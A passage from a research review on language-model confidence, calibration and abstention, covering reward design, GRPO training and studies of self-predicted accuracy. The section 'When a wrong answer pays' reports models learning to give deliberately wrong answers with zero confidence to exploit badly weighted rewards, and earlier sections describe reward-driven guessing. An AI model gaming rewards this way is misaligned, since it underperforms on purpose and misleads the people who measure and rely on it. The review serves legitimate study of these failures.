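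Temperature scaling also does not correct overconfident wording. The models in *Relying on the Unreliable* still preferred emphatic phrases to hedged ones at the highest temperature. A user who sees the answer but not the probabilities would therefore notice no improvement.

Recalibration that works on one kind of question may not work on others. Xiao, Hou and colleagues fitted a temperature for OLMo 2 7B on questions from three exams. It cut ECE from 0.16 to 0.07 on other questions from the same exams, but only from 0.13 to 0.12 on a different science exam. One temperature may not suit every kind of question. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small addition to the model that chooses a temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three tests.

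## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reasoning models get much of their skill from training in which a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. This training raises accuracy, but it doesn't reward a model for expressing doubt, and it pushes the model's probabilities towards certainty. It is less clear whether the training makes a model worse at telling its wrong answers from its right ones, because the few controlled comparisons give different results depending on when in the process researchers measure confidence.

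### How the reward works

The method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits problems with a checkable result, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the standard reward:

reward = 1 if the answer matches the reference answer, otherwise 0

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the whole group:

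advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An "I don't know" or a wrong answer full of caveats also gets −0.58. If all eight answers get a reward of 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, although these are the questions on which "I don't know" would be most useful.

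### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that marking of this kind always favours a guess. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected scores are

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. This holds even for a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 times. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

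Their argument is mainly about the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The same arithmetic applies to a training reward of 1 or 0, and the effect is more direct because the reward changes the model itself.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer:

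expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t, and positive only when p is higher. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3, and 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The paper also recommends stating the threshold in the question, because a model can't determine how much guessing is appropriate without being given the penalty for a mistake.

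Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on 70 questions and a 20% chance on another 30.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 | 69 | 31 | 69 | −24 |
| Answers only the 70 easier ones | 63 | 7 | 63 | 42 |

With no penalty, a model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart also scores 69, so knowing the difference adds nothing to the score. With a penalty of 3, the same model does best by declining every question and scoring zero, because its overall chance of being right, 69%, is below the 75% threshold for answering. Knowing the difference then adds 42 points.

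The 1-or-0 reward encourages one kind of error awareness, because a model that notices a mistake halfway through its reasoning can fix it and get the reward. But the model gets nothing for flagging an error it can't fix, which is what a user most needs to hear about. The reward therefore does nothing to encourage this second ability, though it doesn't follow that training destroys it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding correctness alone often worsens calibration and increases wrong answers on other kinds of problem, and it adds a score for stated confidence to the reward.

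### From a small advantage to near certainty

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that likelihood training favours calibration, while reward training sharpens a model's probabilities. A simple example shows the difference. Take a type of question that has two possible answers, where the first is right 60% of the time and the model can't tell in which cases. The model gives the first answer with probability q. Likelihood training, whose loss is proper, pushes q towards 0.6, the actual frequency. Reward training instead maximises

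expected reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1. The model does best by always giving the first answer, however small its advantage. Preference training can have a similar effect, but here it doesn't depend on any bias in the people or reward models that rate the answers. Perfectly accurate marking produces it too.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested Qwen3 8B on problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students. Over the course of GRPO training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy improved, but the model also became overconfident in wrong answers.

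Confidence inflated in this way can still discriminate between right and wrong answers, as Xie and colleagues' results for Qwen3 4B show. They sorted its answers to yes-or-no reading questions into ten equal groups by token probability. Average confidence rounds to 1.000 in nine of the groups, but accuracy rises steadily across those nine, from 65% in the lowest to 99.7% in the highest.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may degrade stated confidence more than token probabilities, as preference training can. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models trained on correctness rewards give the same few values of stated confidence for right and wrong answers.

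### Three kinds of further training for Qwen3 4B

Xie and colleagues also tested their argument by training Qwen3 4B further in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0, and DPO. Each version trained for 1,600 steps on the same data, drawn from seven tasks. For the four tasks with a fixed set of answers, confidence was the probability of the chosen answer divided by the total probability of all the allowed ones. For grade-school maths and two kinds of trivia test, the researchers showed the model its answer, asked "Is this answer correct?" and calculated

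confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Version of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO left discrimination almost unchanged and lowered ECE. Xie and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which fits the GRPO figures, since accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8 points. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that supervised training improves confidence than that reward training harms it.

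The starting model had already been through GRPO, the last step in Qwen3's original training. If reinforcement learning does most of its damage the first time it is used, this experiment would not detect it. A better test would start from a version of the model that had not been through reinforcement learning.

The results are also harder to interpret because the training data included examples in which the model judged whether an answer was correct, and GRPO rewarded it for judging correctly. This may be why average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.85 on the three tasks that used the yes-or-no question, but fell from 0.79 to 0.78 on the four that didn't. The supervised version learned from the same labelled judgements, so part of its improvement came from being taught to judge answers. This can't explain all of the improvement, since its AUROC also rose from 0.79 to 0.86 on the four tasks with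 fixed answers.

DPO's lower average comes almost entirely from the maths task, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.63; the average over the other six tasks hardly changed. The researchers used an empty reply as the worse answer in each maths pair, so the model learned to prefer a right solution to no solution, which doesn't help it tell right solutions from wrong ones. I would not take this as evidence about DPO in general.

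Supervised training made it possible for a user to choose how cautious a question-answering system should be. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents when the model's confidence in a trivia answer is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

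### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a model that had not been trained to reason at length. They trained it in three ways on maths problems from the same two collections.

- In supervised fine-tuning, it learned from solutions written by a larger reasoning model, keeping only those with the right final answer.
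- In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and GRPO rewarded them with 1 or 0.
- In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the probabilities that the larger model gave to each token.

The researchers never asked the model how sure it was. They measured confidence from the k likeliest next tokens at each point in a solution:

confidence = −(1/k) × Σ log P(token)

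This is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, because the other tokens then have tiny probabilities and large negative logarithms.

The researchers tested whether the model's confidence at the first token, before any reasoning, predicted which problems it would solve. They counted a problem as solved if the most common answer among many attempts was right. They also tested whether confidence after reasoning helped to choose among finished solutions. For this, they averaged confidence over each solution, kept the most confident 10%, and took the most common answer among those. The reported results are averages over four maths tests.

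| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The version trained by reinforcement learning is the worst at judging difficulty beforehand, yet its confidence is the most useful for choosing among finished solutions. Its AUROC before reasoning was below 0.5 on all four tests. Three of the tests are small, but the fourth has 500 problems, of which the model failed to solve about 84, so its below-chance AUROC of 0.255 there is unlikely to be noise.

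An AUROC of 0.320 means that the model tended to start more confidently on problems it went on to fail. The measure is still informative, since reversing the scale would give 0.68, better than any other version. But it measures the model's confidence in the first word of its reasoning, which may have little to do with any prediction of success. For example, a model that starts some kinds of problem with a stock phrase would score as confident on them. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the model would output if asked to predict its own success.

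The gain after reasoning is also less reliable than it looks, because about half of the 5.4-point improvement comes from one competition with 30 problems, AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29% to 41%. Taking only the most confident solution gave 56.9%, slightly worse than an ordinary vote. Even so, the reinforcement-trained version differs fairly sharply from the other two trained versions, where filtering by confidence lowered accuracy by about five points.

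Li and colleagues stopped generating a solution and discarded it when the model's confidence over a recent stretch of text fell below a threshold. On the competition problems, this worked best for the supervised version. Cutting text to 30% of the full budget raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%. The reinforcement-trained version improved from 21.6% to 25.1% at half the budget, but its accuracy was only 22.9% at 30% of the budget.

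How confidence changes during a solution explains much of this. In the reinforcement-trained version, right and wrong solutions to the AIME 2024 problems began with almost the same confidence, which diverged only once the model had committed to an approach. Stopping early can therefore discard right solutions before confidence can distinguish them from wrong ones. In the distilled version, right solutions began with higher confidence, but wrong ones overtook them later. Averaging confidence over the whole solution therefore mixes the useful early values with the misleading later ones.

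### Why there is no single answer

Whether reinforcement learning harms error awareness depends on which judgement someone needs. The reinforcement-trained model's confidence would mislead a company that wants to send hard problems to a stronger model before any reasoning starts. But if the company can generate many solutions to each problem and wants to pick the best, the same model's confidence is the most helpful of the three.

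Most users instead have one answer to each of many questions and want to know which answers to check. Choosing among solutions to the same problem doesn't test this, because a model could rank those solutions well and still be more confident on hard problems than on easy ones. On AIME 2024, Li and colleagues found that confidence separated right solutions from wrong ones most clearly in the reinforcement-trained version, but that is one test with 30 problems. Xie and colleagues measured discrimination across questions directly and found almost no change in a model that had already had this kind of training.

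The measured effect also depends on the comparison. Training can improve confidence compared with an untuned model, leave it unchanged compared with one that has already had reinforcement learning, and do worse than supervised training on the same data. In their review of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues call the effect of post-training "not yet well-established", which still seems right.

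### Whether long reasoning hurts self-assessment

Reinforcement learning also tends to make models reason for longer, which may affect self-assessment separately from the reward. In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better but were not consistently better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and in some series the smallest model was best at this. The researchers conclude that long, deterministic reasoning improves performance but makes accurate self-evaluation harder. When they trained small models on the reasoning of large ones, the small models developed the same weakness.

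This is the most direct evidence that improving a model's reasoning can make it less aware of its errors. Its main limitation, as Liu and colleagues point out, is that all the tasks involved manipulating digits. A model can do such a task by following a fixed procedure, and may continue with complete confidence after one mistake. The result might be different for questions about facts or judgement.

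One possible mechanism is that the reasoning makes the final answer look certain. Once a model has written "so the total is 42", the probability that its final answer is 42 is close to 1, whether or not the working is correct. Any doubt would show in the probabilities of earlier steps. This would explain why averaging confidence over a whole solution can be useful for a reinforcement-trained model even if the probability of its final answer is not. It doesn't explain why the same average misled users of the supervised and distilled versions.

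Liu and colleagues' review cites two more studies that found no benefit from reasoning. Barkan and colleagues (2025) found that leading models predict their own success better than chance, but reasoning models do so no better than others. Hwang and colleagues found no correlation between reasoning ability and awareness of task difficulty, even when models only had to estimate how complex a reading exercise was. No benefit is a weaker result than the harm Sha and colleagues found. Both studies also concern judgements about a task, and a model may be better or worse at judging a finished answer.

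There is also some evidence in the other direction. In Cacioli's MMLU test, the thinking version of Qwen3 Next 80B had a better AUROC than the ordinary version, although its higher accuracy may explain that. Reasoning models also often catch their easier mistakes before they answer, so they could score lower on the errors that remain and still be better at detecting errors overall.

One could separate these explanations by giving a single model the same questions with different limits on the length of its reasoning. The analysis would include only questions the model gets wrong at every limit and a matched set it always gets right, so the errors would be the same throughout. If the model's confidence distinguished the two sets less well as its reasoning grew longer, the reasoning itself would be responsible.

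### Questions that have no answer

Reasoning models often answer questions they should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lacked necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it when the dose is prescribed per kilogram. Others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing.

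Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary versions they came from, even on maths and science questions. They often invented information that a question left out, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further.

The two models that showed this drop, s1.1 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, learned to reason by imitating written solutions from other models, so the drop doesn't show what a 1-or-0 reward does. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers released the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that post-training as a whole made Tülu 3 abstain more often when it should, except on questions with missing context. But the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers,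 reduced abstention, as the guessing incentive predicts.

Abstention also differs from error awareness. Detecting that a question omits the dog's weight requires reading the question carefully, whereas detecting a wrong answer to a complete question requires judging the answer. A model may also detect a problem but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with a carefully written system prompt, so at least part of the problem is a tendency to answer regardless, although they doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying reasoning.

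*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that models detect missing information more often than they act on it. The researchers compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned counterparts. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if they found that it was. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, though this difference came mainly from four of the six families. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and they abstained less accurately than the 83 people in a small comparison study.

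The researchers then marked the sentences in which a model reasoned about missing information. The models identified the gap within about the first 25% of their reasoning but kept going, often for longer than on answerable questions. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks more like a failure of control than of monitoring, because the models registered the problem but still tried to produce an answer.

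Reinforcement learning can also correct this behaviour. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GRPO again, but about 60% of their training questions were unanswerable, and the reward discouraged further reasoning once the model had settled whether anything was missing. In models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inevitably cause the earlier decline in abstention. A model trained only on answerable questions can't earn a reward by declining to answer.

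But a model can abstain more without having better judgement. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that were fine-tuned to abstain and could consult retrieved documents. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before fine-tuning. But it attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

The questions the model declined were only somewhat harder for it than the rest. Before the fine-tuning, it had answered 43% of them correctly, compared with about 57% of the answerable questions it still attempted. The fine-tuning had mostly made it answer "I don't know" more often, with limited ability to pick out the questions it would get wrong. Researchers should make the same check before treating a fall in abstention after reward training as a loss of error awareness, because a model can guess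 more often while its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

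## Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training can greatly improve a model's predictions of which questions it will get right. But on unfamiliar topics, these predictions mostly reflect how strongly the model favours one answer, so they don't flag mistakes it makes consistently. Rewarding a model for stating its confidence honestly usually improves calibration, but findings conflict on whether it also helps the model distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

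### Ten models trained on their own results

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MedMCQA (a collection of medical exam questions), and a set of arithmetic problems the researchers generated. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had four-option and ten-option versions, which makes five datasets.

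The training had three steps.

1. The original model reads a question and its options, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the right option. This probability is the model's accuracy on that question.
2. A copy of the model reads the same question, with an instruction to estimate its chance of being right instead of answering.
3. A linear probe turns the copy's final activations into a number from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the probe and a small set of added weights to bring this number closer to the accuracy from step 1.

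The copy can't improve its score by changing its answers, because the target comes from the original model. The researchers held back whole topics for the final test, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and multiplication by a single digit.

With training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the held-back topics rose from 0.04 to 0.73. It rose for every model on every dataset.

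This comparison probably overstates the effect of training, because the first figure comes from a percentage that the model wrote and the second from a probe. An untrained probe produces arbitrary numbers, so it has no "before" figure. But a trained probe can predict correctness fairly well even if the model itself has not been trained to judge its answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.55 on trivia questions, while a probe on the unchanged model's activations at the end of its answer reached 0.81. Training a probe on each of the ten models without adjusting any other weights would show how much of the rise to 0.73 came from switching to a probe.

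### Accuracy and consistency

Yax and colleagues also measured how strongly each model favoured one option, whether or not it was right:

consistency = 1 − H(answer probabilities) / log(number of options)

where H is entropy. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

One of their arithmetic problems is 48213 × 87, with the answer choices 4134231, 4194531 (correct), 4194831 and 4164531. The table shows four invented ways a model might respond.

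| How the model responds | Probability of the right option | Probability of the likeliest wrong option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always right | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| Torn between two options | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Almost always picks 4194831 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.98 |

If confidence follows accuracy, it will be near zero in the last row. If it follows consistency, it will be the same in the last row as in the first, and the user will get no warning that the answers in the last row are probably wrong.

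On the held-back medical topics, trained confidence mostly followed consistency. Qwen3.5 9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was about right on questions it reliably answered correctly, but far too high on many that it reliably got wrong. The confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess, although the model was less accurate than that on many questions. On the held-back multiplication problems, the same model's confidence followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency.

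The other models generally showed the same pattern. Yax and colleagues attribute it to how much the test questions differ from the training questions. Multiplying by a one-digit number is much like the other arithmetic in the training set, whereas ophthalmology is a new subject. As this explanation predicts, models trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency when tested on science and medicine.

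Across all 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training set, the more confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49). This correlation is weaker evidence than the switch between subjects because 24,000 of the questions are arithmetic, and the trend may partly reflect some other difference between arithmetic and the rest.

The order of learning also suggests two separate signals. Early in training on science and medicine, confidence tracked consistency on all the questions. Later, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-back ones. The models had apparently learned whether they answered particular questions, and closely related ones, correctly. Yax and colleagues compare this to third-person knowledge, since an outside observer could learn the same thing from enough marked answers. They compare consistency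 tracking to first-person knowledge, because it reflects the model's own state and works on any topic.

To test whether the probe simply copied consistency from the last layer, where the model computes its answer probabilities, the researchers retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network. Its predictions got worse (r = 0.55) but still followed consistency on science and medicine. Its extra ability to follow accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

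Even when training works as intended, it can produce predictions that are well calibrated but have no discrimination. Suppose a model is nearly certain of its answers to 100 questions, 80 of those answers are right, and nothing inside the model distinguishes the other 20, perhaps because it learned them from its training text in the same way as the right ones. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then 0.8 for every answer, which matches the model's overall accuracy but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

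The predictions came before the answer, so they couldn't use the signal that Kumaran and colleagues found just after it. A model might still detect some of these errors after answering.

It is hard to say how many errors a model makes consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error only if the model's likeliest answer is wrong and 15 further attempts all agree with it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model repeated four of its nine errors on trivia questions in three further attempts, and Claude Sonnet repeated two of its eight. Those samples are tiny, and three attempts are a much weaker test than 15. The models' stated confidence distinguished correct answers from errors with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement between attempts. A strong model's stated confidence may therefore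 reflect more than its tendency to repeat an answer.

### Teaching a model to report what it knows

Chatbot users see a model's words but not a probe's output, so other researchers have trained models to state their confidence. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all. Cacioli calls this count self-consistency, but it requires an answer key, so it is closer to what Yax and colleagues call accuracy than to what they call consistency.

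Cacioli first trained the model, as planned, only on questions for which its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining examples had a confidence target of 95%, and AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Training on all 2,000 questions raised AUROC to 0.77 on new trivia questions. Shuffling the same confidence targets between questions gave an AUROC of 0.50, so the unshuffled targets had taught the model more than a new way of writing its replies.

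The trained model almost always predicted one of two values. It gave about half its answers a 5% chance of being correct, and these included about 77% of its errors, which would be very useful to someone deciding what to check. But its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Learning from wrong answers is unlikely to be the main reason, because accuracy fell just as much in the first attempt, which excluded questions whose most common answer was wrong. The successful version was an unplanned second attempt on one small model, so the result needs replication.

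Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained five small open models to say whether they knew the answer to a trivia question. They asked each model for the answer in one prompt and, in a separate prompt, for a "yes" or "no" on whether it knew the answer. A right answer with a "yes" earned two points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earned none, and any answer with a "no" earned one. They made many copies of each model with small random changes to its weights, scored the copies, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better ones.

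After training, the d′ for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. Fleming and Lau's warning about using d′ in this way applies here, but AUROC also rose, to about 0.75 in the three Qwen models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy hardly changed, from 42.9% to 41.9%. This is a fairly clean dissociation, since a single model's error awareness improved while its accuracy on the task did not.

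Park and colleagues also tested whether the model had only learned which questions look difficult. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B half of a set of question-and-answer pairs about invented events, then trained it to judge its knowledge of real trivia. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised judging its knowledge of them. Someone who didn't know which facts the model had learned would struggle to make these judgments. The training also carried over to a prompt that let the model reply "I don't know" instead of answering.

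This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that a signal about the model's own state transfers to new topics. It doesn't show that the signal identifies mistakes the model makes consistently, because a model could get the same scores by detecting when it has no firm answer.

### Why honest reporting pays

Reinforcement learning can train accuracy and confidence together if the reward also depends on the stated confidence. The most common choice is the Brier score with its sign reversed. If the model states confidence c, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

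confidence reward = −(c − z)²

For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is highest when c equals p, so honest reporting scores best. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 loses 0.21 points on average, stating 0.5 loses 0.25 and stating 1 loses 0.30. Many rules that look just as reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between c and z, stating 0.7 would lose 0.42 points on average and stating 1 only 0.30, so exaggerating would score better.

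The Brier reward has a serious flaw when a model can choose its answer as well as its confidence. The term p(1 − p) is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so the model can avoid any cost by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues' method adds a point for a right answer:

reward = z − (c − z)²

An honest model's expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This is never negative and rises with p, so the reward is highest when the model gives its best available answer and reports its confidence honestly.

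The reward above can be derived from the quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed to discourage guessing, in which a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points at confidence threshold t. Stating a confidence of 0.7 is like agreeing to answer at every threshold up to 0.7. Adding up the quiz scores over all those thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t) on each, gives exactly this reward. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that every reward that encourages both honesty and effort is a weighted sum of this kind, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

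### When a wrong answer pays

If the confidence part of the reward counts double, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of success, p, is below 0.5. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative, while a deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0. For a question with a 30% chance of success, the honest attempt is worth −0.12.

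Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit this. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on questions about a set of documents after the researchers removed two documents at random. The log score is ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so it penalizes confident errors very heavily.

| Reward | A deliberate error pays if the chance of success is below | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
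|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, where a deliberate error is most likely to benefit the model. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

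A model that deliberately gives many wrong answers and states zero confidence in them could have a high AUROC, and so score very well on error awareness. Anyone who trains confidence this way should therefore also report accuracy on hard questions.

The theory shows when a model can get more reward by cheating, but not whether it will learn to do so in training. On one set of maths problems, the two badly balanced rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another, they did little harm, although the model got only about a third of the hard problems right. A reward that is safe in theory can also work badly. A model trained with one hybrid of the Brier and log scores solved 33% of the easy problems in the first set, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correctness. This may be because the hybrid gives very little reward for an attempt that will probably fail.

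### Whether discrimination improves

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that training Qwen3 8B on maths problems with three methods that reward calibrated confidence improved calibration but worsened discrimination. ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, and AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The Brier reward should encourage discrimination as well as calibration, since it is higher when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

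The proposed cause is that the model rarely tries a low number. Before this training, fewer than 5% of its responses had a confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, and the push towards each confidence value depends on how often it comes up:

push towards c = P(c) × (expected reward for c − average expected reward)

If the model states 40% once in a thousand responses, the push toward 40% is at most a thousandth of a point, even when 40% would be exactly right. Training can much more easily shift all the stated confidences from one common value to another, say from 95% to 85%. That lowers ECE without separating any right answers from wrong ones.

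The remedy is a round of supervised training beforehand. The researchers collected 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target:

target = ½ × share of the 50 that were right + ½ × z

If 20 of the 50 responses were right, the confidence target was 0.70 for each right response and 0.20 for each wrong one. The training set had the same number of examples for each target value, so the model trained on low targets as often as high ones. It learned to state confidence from all the responses, but learned reasoning only from the right ones.

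This first stage improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods the researchers tried. With the Brier reward, average AUROC on eight maths benchmarks rose from 0.82 to 0.86 and ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09. On eight benchmarks of general questions, AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* finds the same clustering even in models trained for calibration and attributes it to the use of written numbers. It proposes calculating confidence with a readout that training can adjust directly, as Yax and colleagues did with their probe.

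The decline in discrimination seen in the training curves mostly does not appear on the same paper's maths benchmarks. The original model had an average AUROC of 0.72 on these benchmarks, and four of the five methods reached 0.78 to 0.82 without the remedy. The choice of questions may explain part of the discrepancy. The benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, but the three methods with falling curves trained only on problems that the model solved some of the time, so knowing which problems were easy helped it little.

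*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) also found that a Brier reward improved discrimination. The AUROCs below are for stated confidence on maths problems with numerical answers.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correctness + Brier | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CALIBER | 0.81 | 0.80 |

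The figures make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose the best version from each training run. But the differences are large, and they suggest that training with a correctness reward alone can make a model's stated confidence nearly useless.

In CALIBER, a model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it predicts the share of its attempts at the problem that will succeed, and after answering, it predicts whether that particular answer is right. When the researchers trained only the first prediction in the larger model, that prediction had a very low ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of only 0.51. The model had learned little more than its average success rate. When they trained both, the second prediction had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.80.

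Calibration can also transfer to new subjects when discrimination doesn't. After CALIBER training on maths, the smaller model's ECE on GPQA's science questions fell from 0.42 to 0.09, but its AUROC stayed at 0.58. The larger model's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

Most of an apparent improvement in calibration can come from the model learning its average success rate, especially on hard tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that acts in steps was right on 5.7% of its steps, but its average confidence was 47.5%. Training lowered its average confidence to between 8% and 16%, which by itself removes most of the calibration error. AUROC early in a task rose by 0.05 to 0.10, so the model also learned something about which attempts would fail, but much less than the drop in calibration error suggests.

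### Matching confidence to repetition

A different approach trains a model to report how strongly it favors an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers call this faithful calibration, and they usually measure the strength of the preference by asking the same question several times. If a model gives the same answer in seven of ten attempts, it should report 70% confidence in that answer.

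Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models for matching their stated confidence to this kind of repetition. Smaller parts of the reward covered correct answers, ordinary calibration and format. The model also had to predict how faithful its own confidence statements were:

accuracy of the prediction = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − measured faithfulness)²

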